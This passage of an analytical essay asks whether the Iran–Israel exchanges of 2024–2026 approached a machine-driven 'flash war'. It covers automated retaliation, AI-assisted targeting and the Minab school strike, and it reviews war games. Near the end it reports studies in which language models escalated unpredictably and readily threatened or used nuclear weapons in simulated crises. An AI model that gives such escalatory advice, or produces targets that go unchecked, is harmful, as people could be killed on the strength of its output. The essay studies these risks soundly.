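One interpretation is that calibration failed gradually, because after each limited round the governments came to believe they could risk a bigger one. Iran did not carry out its threats to answer the Israeli strikes of April and October 2024, so Israeli leaders could reasonably have concluded that those threats were weaker than they sounded. In June 2025, the United States bombed three nuclear sites, and Iran's retaliation hit a US base once and killed no one. If American leaders expected a similarly limited response in February 2026, they badly underestimated Iran's retaliation.

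Missile defence could have strengthened this lesson. Space4Peace's *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War* argues that leaders who feel protected by reliable missile defences may see less risk in attacking. The article accepts that defences can also prevent war, and suggests that Ukraine's lack of them encouraged Russia to invade in 2022. By this argument, the interceptors that gave the Israeli cabinet days of calm in April 2024 also made a later attack on Iran look less dangerous.

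The earlier rounds also made the later ones physically easier. FPRI says that the failure of Iran's air defences in June 2025 was more than a year in the making. Israel struck Iran's S-300 batteries in 2024 and also attacked two early-warning radars near the Iraqi border. There is little hard evidence that it destroyed every battery, but most of the S-300 sites were empty afterwards. The October 2024 strikes, which Iran could accept as a limited reply, therefore helped Israel launch a surprise attack eight months later that looked unlimited.

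The other interpretation is that governments chose each later war separately, for reasons of their own. Iran and Israel went 230 days without attacking each other directly between Israel's October 2024 reply and the June 2025 war, and 249 days between the ceasefire and the 2026 war. Leaders had months to reconsider, consult and negotiate. Israel prepared its June attack in detail, and a new American president was willing to bomb sites that his predecessor had wanted to protect.

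The governments also said what might make them fight again. Three days after the June ceasefire, Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, warned that the truce would last only as long as Iran did not try to rebuild its nuclear or missile programmes. Trump said he was prepared to resume strikes. These statements describe a policy of using force for particular aims, which fits the control reading, in which leaders rather than machines drive escalation.

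The slow-failure interpretation explains Iran's behaviour poorly. The Washington Institute describes Iran's 2024 attacks as one-off actions meant to keep it from being drawn into a larger war. Iran did not start either of the later wars, so it can hardly have learned that another round was an acceptable risk. It may have learned that limited replies did not protect it, which would explain why it attacked so much of the region in 2026.

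The idea that trust in missile defences encouraged the 2026 attack also has a problem. Israel and the United States attacked when those defences were weaker, with fewer interceptors in stock than before the June war. They may have relied on the other lesson of June, that they could destroy launchers quickly enough to manage with fewer interceptors. In that case the June war did make the next one seem bearable, but the reason was their success against launchers rather than trust in their defences.

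Both interpretations are compatible with the claim that leaders drove the escalation, since people made the decisions in either case. They differ on whether a limited exchange makes the next one more dangerous. The slow-failure interpretation seems right that the earlier rounds made later attacks easier, particularly for Israel. But it does not explain why Israel and the United States wanted to attack. Their aims concerning Iran's nuclear and missile programmes probably mattered more to their decision to attack.

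Israeli planning documents could show how much the earlier rounds contributed to the June war. If forecasts of Israeli deaths fell after the 2024 attacks, and ministers cited the lower numbers when they approved the war, that would strongly support the slow-failure interpretation. Evidence that the government had committed to the attack before April 2024, and was waiting only for aircraft, intelligence or American support, would support the separate-choices interpretation. American records from before February 2026 could show whether officials expected another reply like the one at Al Udeid.

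On the Iranian side, the most useful evidence would be records of when and why Iran ordered the attacks on the Gulf states and the closure of the strait. Plans from before 2024 would suggest that Iran had always intended to fight a large war this way. If Iran instead issued new orders after June 2025 because restraint had failed, that would show that the limited exchanges had changed its policy.

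The coming months may also test whether leaders went to war because their losses in earlier rounds had been small. Everyone involved has suffered heavy losses in the 2026 war, so if that explanation is right, these leaders should now be more cautious. If they return to full-scale fighting while they are short of interceptors and the strait is closed, a belief that their losses would be tolerable would be a much less convincing explanation.

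## Which conditions of a flash war were present

Governments ordered every new round of fighting between Iran and Israel, including the 2026 war, so none of it was a flash war in the strict sense. It is harder to say how close the exchanges came to one. The table compares the exchanges of 2024 and 2025 with the seven conditions required for the chain of events that Altmann and Sauer describe. Some entries are judgements, because neither country publishes what its weapons may do without permission.

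| Condition | April 2024 | October 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated forces on both sides that react to each other | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Authority for machines to strike back | Absent | Absent | No sign of it |
| Decisions forced within seconds or minutes | Only in air defence | Only in air defence | In air defence and probably in launcher hunting |
| Doubt over whether an act was intended | Very little | Very little | Yes, on the last morning |
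| Advantage in striking first | Small | Growing | Large |
| Forces close together | Absent | Absent | Partly, with Israeli aircraft over Iran |
| No working channel to stop | Messages got through | Messages got through | A phone call came just in time |

A flash war differs from other unplanned wars in that machines react to each other and are allowed to strike back. The other conditions make this chain of reactions faster or harder to stop. Several of them can also push human leaders into a war they did not want, so their presence in June 2025 was dangerous even without automated forces.

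### No loop between the machines

A flash war requires a chain of reactions, but each encounter between an Iranian missile and Israeli defences ended after one reaction, the launch of interceptors. The missile could not react to the interceptor fired at it, and nothing suggests that an Iranian computer was set to launch another missile if the first failed.

The timing of the 2024 exchanges is good evidence that no machine had authority to strike back. More than 300 Iranian weapons flew towards Israel in April 2024, and no Israeli weapon hit Iran for five days. If Israel had switched on a system for automatic retaliation, that attack would surely have triggered it. This evidence does not depend on either government's claims about its own restraint.

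Timing is much less informative for June 2025, because Israeli aircraft were already circling over Iran and attacking launchers. A strike shortly after a launch would look the same from outside whether a person or a machine had ordered it. The same problem arose in 2026, when the Institute for the Study of War (2026) reported that Israel had struck a launcher in Zanjan province after missiles had left the site. No public account describes a drone or aircraft firing at a launcher without approval. But if either side automates counter-strikes, it will probably start with strikes on launchers, because they may drive away within minutes.

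Even the best-known attempt to automate retaliation kept some people involved. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which by most accounts would have checked for a response from the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If none came, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Perimeter was meant for a government that feared losing its leaders. If Hoffmann is right, Iran responded to the same fear in 2026 by delegating authority to junior commanders instead.

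### Seconds for the crews, days for the cabinets

The exchanges ran on several clocks at once.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| An officer decides whether to fire an interceptor | Seconds |
| A ballistic missile flies from Iran to Israel | About 12 minutes |
| An Israeli fighter flies to Tehran | Well over an hour |
| Iran fires its next salvo in the June 2025 war | Usually hours |
| Israel replies to the April 2024 attack | 5 days |
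| Iran replies to the Damascus strike | 12 days |
| Israel replies to the October 2024 attack | 25 days |

A ballistic missile takes about 12 minutes to fly from Iran to Israel, while the Israeli cabinet took five days to choose a single radar as its target. The rapid part of the April exchange was over before the deliberation that settled its outcome had properly begun.

According to Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025), Iran has replied faster each time, taking twelve days after the Damascus strike, four after Nasrallah's death and only hours in June 2025. In 2026, Iran began to retaliate within two hours of the first strikes, according to The Aviationist (2026), a little sooner than one would expect based on the American announcement of the attack. The Institute for the Study of War counted 20 Iranian barrages at Israel before the end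 of that day, an average of at most 72 minutes apart.

This trend moves toward what writers on flash wars fear, but orders written in advance and authority delegated to junior commanders explain it better than automation does. Crews have to bring out a launcher and raise its missile, which keeps the interval well above machine speed, although it could shrink to minutes if they kept their missiles ready in the open.

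### Doubt, distance and a way to stop

Anderson, Keating and Patja (2026), in the Lawfare podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating*, recall the Cold War's most famous false alarm, when a Soviet early-warning system mistook light reflecting off clouds for an American missile launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was unsure whether an attack was happening. He did not report one, but waited a few minutes to see whether the error would correct itself.

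In 2024 no one had to recognize a false alarm, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Iran announced that it would attack, launched hundreds of weapons and announced that it had finished. The only real uncertainty in the April exchange was about Israel's strike near Isfahan, and Iranian officials used that uncertainty to avoid retaliating. If an automated system had identified the weapon and its origin within seconds, there would have been no such uncertainty to justify overlooking the attack.

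Uncertainty about intent was more dangerous on the last morning of the June 2025 war. Israel could have interpreted the missiles fired around the disputed ceasefire deadline as a deliberate breach, the result of a late order, or the action of a unit that had not heard about the ceasefire. Israeli aircraft were on their way before anyone had established which explanation was correct.

Distance gave the two sides much of their time to respond. Iran's main launch areas are some 1,600 kilometres from Israel, whereas the drone swarms in Altmann and Sauer's scenario operate close to each other. Israeli aircraft over Iran in June 2025 were close to Iranian forces, but as far as is known, people flew them or controlled them remotely, and Iran had few working air defences left.

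Outsiders also kept communication open, through Swiss diplomats in April 2024, American messages in October and Trump's call to Netanyahu in June 2025. Brown, Gould and Hamilton, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, suggest a treaty requiring every country to build an automatic circuit breaker into its military AI. The circuit breaker would use an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. When the metric rose too fast, attacking systems on all sides would pause while their sensors kept working.

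They admit that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying below the threshold. Their proposal also assumes that enemies would trust each other's software to stop, even without a powerful ally to restrain them, as the United States restrained Israel in June 2025.

### Why a mistaken interceptor usually wastes only a missile

If Israeli software generated a track for a missile that did not exist and an Arrow battery fired at it, Israel would lose an interceptor worth perhaps $2 to 4 million and have one fewer for the next attack. Nothing would land in Iran, so Iran would have no strike to retaliate against.

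Now suppose the software is also allowed to fire at the place the missile seemed to come from. A real warhead lands in Iran, which had not attacked. If Iran has the same kind of system, that system correctly detects an attack and fires back, as designed. One mistake has then led to two real attacks, so an error rate that is tolerable for interceptors could be disastrous for automated counter-strikes.

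An interceptor launch is harmless only if the interceptor hits a weapon or nothing at all. If it hits an aircraft with people aboard, the consequences depend on whose aircraft it is. In 2003, Patriot crews killed allied airmen, which led to an inquiry but no new fighting. Iran killed civilians when it shot down flight 752, which led to a diplomatic dispute. If an automated battery shot down an enemy airliner or a crewed aircraft during a pause in the fighting, the enemy's government might treat it as an attack and retaliate.

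The same danger exists at sea, where a defensive system may fire at crewed ships a few kilometres away. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026) describes a war game held at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025. Its author, Joshua Keating, who covers foreign policy for the news site Vox, played a Chinese military leader. In the game, an AI hub that coordinated the defences of a Chinese naval force near Taiwan malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed US troops. This brought the two countries close to war, even though the hub's purpose was defensive.

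A battle management system can also blur the distinction between nuclear and conventional attacks by choosing which unit fires. Stephen Herzog, a specialist in nuclear arms control, gave Keating the example of an American long-range missile that fails to launch. Software might immediately assign its target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. That would be a sensible military choice, but China would have seconds instead of minutes to work out whether the weapon was nuclear.

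None of these exceptions applied to Israel's defence against Iran's ballistic missiles in 2024. Its interceptors engaged uncrewed weapons high above the ground, in airspace that neighbouring countries had largely closed or cleared, and a separate organisation decided whether to strike Iran. Missile defence would be more dangerous if a government connected its missile-defence software to its offensive weapons to save time.

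### Where computers did speed up the attack

AI made it easier to choose what to bomb in both 2025 and 2026. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press, in an account carried by Euronews, that before the June 2025 war the military used AI to sift quickly through large amounts of data on possible targets. Officers sorted the options into categories such as leadership, military and infrastructure. This officer had to compile a list of Iranian generals, including where they worked and spent their free time. Israel also used spies, and a former intelligence officer said the wider preparations had taken at least three years.

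The work with AI began in October 2024, a month before Netanyahu said he had ordered attack plans and eight months before the attack, so faster analysis did not produce a hasty decision. But it probably made the plan more attractive, because ministers could expect to kill more commanders and destroy more launchers on the first night.

American forces used AI on a much larger scale in 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes their main tool, Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It identifies targets, suggests which unit should attack and with what weapons, and lets a commander select the strike by clicking on a screen. Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, helped commanders produce and rank target lists. After an attack, Maven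 and Claude together could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Reports describe almost 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, or about one every 48 seconds, but differ on who carried them out. TWZ, a military news site, attributed them to the US military alone, citing an American official. The Institute for the Study of War attributed nearly the same number to the United States and Israel together, and added that Israel claimed to have struck 500 targets.

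Even at such a rate, people could have had more than 48 seconds to approve each strike, because pilots can work through a list that others have spent months checking. But the Washington Examiner commentary *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* says that AI created the first day's list at great speed. If so, the time for checking could have been short. The Pentagon has not published how much time passed between the creation of a target and its approval, which would settle the question.

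Admiral Cooper insists that people make the final decisions, but he says in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* that AI can reduce work that takes hours or even days to seconds. His spokesman, quoted in the Jewish World Review, said that AI did the initial screening so that human analysts could focus on higher-level analysis and verification.

Critics reply that the final decision could become "a mere formality", in the words of Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, whom Klare quotes. One reason is automation bias, psychologists' term for the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. In one experiment described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, participants given a very reliable but imperfect aid for a monitoring task did worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid had not flagged,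 and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

The total number of targets can't show whether officers checked them properly. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If each took ten minutes to review, about seven officers working eight-hour shifts could have checked them all. The reviews would have taken about 85 people if each target needed two hours for fresh imagery and legal advice. Both review times are invented, but a large headquarters could have supplied either number of people.

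The critics' strongest case is the strike on a girls' school in Minab, where an American cruise missile killed more than 170 people, most of them children, on the first day of the 2026 war. Defense One (2026) argues that the strike shows that Maven moves faster than people can check its targets. It lists the usual steps between finding a target and attacking it: a specialist chooses the munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, planners build the target into a war plan, and operations staff turn that plan into orders. Maven compresses at least some of these steps, and at each one somebody could notice that the target is a school.

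The available evidence points more directly to bad data. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence had not updated its records. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But Klare also reports a preliminary finding by Central Command that the site had entered an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. These accounts are compatible, because outdated records would mislead a careful planner at any speed, but a slower process would have given people more chances to discover the error. In the Lawfare podcast, Keating considers AI's role in the strike less important than the outdated information and the Pentagon's wish to loosen its rules for protecting civilians.

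The targeting did not form a flash-war loop, because no Iranian machine was reacting to Maven. Maven reacted to reports about American strikes, and Iran's leaders and commanders replied by launching missiles over hours and days. Faster targeting affects escalation more indirectly, by giving the weaker side less time before it loses its leaders and weapons. In the 2026 war, Israel used a new, classified AI platform to search hacked street cameras, payment systems and other data for clues to Iranian leaders' movements, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Such tools add to the incentive Horowitz describes to delegate retaliation.

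### What three crises can prove

None of the three exchanges led to a flash war. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows when that would be evidence that flash wars are unlikely.

Suppose Ann thinks automated counter-strike causes unwanted escalation in one in five crises where both sides have it switched on, and Ben thinks it never does. Three such crises in a row without unwanted escalation would have a probability of 1 if Ben is right and 0.8³, or about 0.51, if Ann is right. If that happens, we should use Bayes' rule to multiply the odds of Ann's view against Ben's by 0.51. An observer who started with even odds would then give Ann's view a probability of 34 percent.

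But neither Iran nor Israel appears to have had automated counter-strike during their exchanges. If so, Ann and Ben would both have predicted that no machine would strike back, so the result isn't evidence for either view, and the neutral observer should still give Ann's a 50 percent chance of being right. Even if Ann also thought that automated air defences caused escalation in one crisis in a hundred, she would have put the chance of three crises without it at 97 percent (0.99³), and the observer would only move from 50 to 49 percent.

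Strong evidence against Ann's view would take a long time to collect. Lowering the probability that she is right from one in two to one in twenty would take 14 crises without escalation while the systems were switched on. If she feared escalation in only one crisis in twenty, which would still be alarming between nuclear powers, it would take 59. Counting each of the many salvos in June 2025 as a separate trial does not help, because there was no automated counter-strike for them to trigger. The three exchanges also involved the same two governments, so they are not independent.

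The exchanges do count against the broader claim that any automation at machine speed makes a crisis likely to escape human control. They are a fair test of that claim because automated air defences operated in all three. If the claim gave each exchange a one-in-five chance of escaping human control, the fact that none did would cut the claim's odds by about half. But few serious writers on flash wars hold this view, and Scharre explicitly exempted purely defensive systems.

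The exchanges may also support Horowitz and Reiter's theory that leaders keep such decisions for themselves, but the strength of that support depends on what the two governments could have built. If Israel had a workable system, its choice to leave it off is evidence of political restraint, but if neither country had one, their leaders did not face that choice.

### War games as a substitute

The closest thing to a direct test of automated escalation is a war game. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined a conventional conflict in which the players' forces included AI and autonomous systems. People made the strategic decisions and chose how much autonomy to give their machines. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

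Players also signalled resolve and commitment by changing how much autonomy their systems had. Schelling would have predicted this, but Reiter thinks leaders avoid it, because a machine that will fire by itself makes it harder for its owner to back down. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. Iran sent such a signal in April 2024 when it announced that the matter was "concluded", and understanding it required knowing why a government would say that while its missiles were still in the air.

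Wong and colleagues call their study exploratory, and it draws on a single game. The forces in the game did not exist, so someone had to assume how the machines would behave, and different assumptions might have prevented the escalation. Players also risk nothing when they switch on an imaginary weapon. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published in War on the Rocks, advises against using a war game to get a number. Another War on the Rocks article adds that games played once or twice are valuable mainly for showing how and why players reach their decisions. The RAND game is therefore good evidence that thoughtful people can set off the mechanism unintentionally, but it can't provide Ann's figure of one in five.

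Later games have looked more closely at what people do after a machine has made a mistake. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 people with backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the military or government and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised an American president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait in 2026. It went as follows:

1. The teams recommended a response and set rules for a new AI weapon, which could stay off, help only with targeting or fire automatically. The organisers randomly told them that the weapon was more or less accurate and its crew better or worse trained.
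2. The president used the weapon whatever the team had advised, and it misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia.
3. The teams chose a response to a China that, again at random, wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

China's attitude significantly affected what the teams chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. Teams that had started aggressively almost always continued that way, and even teams that had started with calming moves turned to aggressive ones in about 65 percent of cases. This is discouraging for anyone who thinks human control is enough, because all these choices followed calm discussion among experts. But Lamparth and colleagues wrote the misfire into the script, so the game cannot show how often such weapons misfire. It also included only one decision after the accident, so it could not produce a chain of machines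 reacting to machines.

The Hoover game that Keating played came from the same research programme, and its script also included an accident. His team knew that the AI hub had been 95 percent accurate in tests and could save seconds in an attack. After a tense discussion, they switched it on but required a person to give the final order to fire. Every group made that choice and kept to it however dangerous the crisis became, but the script had the hub fire anyway.

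The RAND players used autonomy to show resolve, while the Hoover players refused to give up the final order. The Hoover result fits Horowitz's view that leaders want to keep control. But his theory makes an exception for governments that fear losing everything before they can respond, and Washington policy staff playing a game are unlikely to feel that fear. Neither game is large enough to show which behaviour is more typical.

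Researchers have also let language models make the decisions. In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) gave the same crisis, over an American destroyer stranded in the Taiwan Strait, to a committee of people and a committee run by an unmodified GPT-4. In a simulation described by Stanford HAI, all five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and the worst was the only one not trained on human feedback. Those models are now old, but Keating reports that a King's College London study from February 2026 found ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini very willing to threaten or use nuclear weapons in simulated crises. He adds that other researchers have made models less aggressive by changing their instructions.

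These experiments concern the other route to a flash war, in which leaders follow a machine's advice. They can show that the advice may be dangerous, but a real president would have time to reject it. The models were also poor at imitating the people who would weigh the advice. When Lamparth and colleagues told them to simulate teams made up only of pacifists or of "aggressive sociopaths", the models' choices did not change significantly.

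### A real episode that would be a fair test

A fair test would need two rivals whose uncrewed ships or aircraft operated close together and were allowed to return fire without human approval. An ambiguous event, such as a collision or a false radar contact, would have to occur when neither government wanted a war. The evidence would be the times the machines recorded. Several exchanges of fire within a minute, before either headquarters knew of the first, would strongly support the warning. Repeated cases, across different crises, in which one side fired and the other's system did not fire back would count against it. Researchers would also need records of encounters in which nothing happened, but militaries have little reason to publish them.

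The short conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025 came closer to the conditions of a flash war in some respects than the exchanges between Iran and Israel. The two countries share a border, and Keating describes it as probably the first conflict in which two nuclear-armed rivals both used AI-augmented weapons. AI-generated misinformation also made it harder to tell what was happening. But without evidence that both sides let AI return fire, rather than just using it in weapons, the conflict was not a full test either.

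The American blockade of Iran could provide a setting for a flash war. In an earlier article that Keating cites, Horowitz imagined President Kennedy enforcing his 1962 blockade of Cuba with weapons programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to pass. The threat might have been convincing, but Kennedy would have had to trust the weapons to interpret every approaching ship correctly. In December 2026 American ships were again enforcing a blockade, and the Guards' navy was promising to break it. If both navies gave uncrewed boats permission to return fire there, the boats could be a few kilometres apart, rather than the 1,600 between Iran and Israel, which might leave no time for a phone call.
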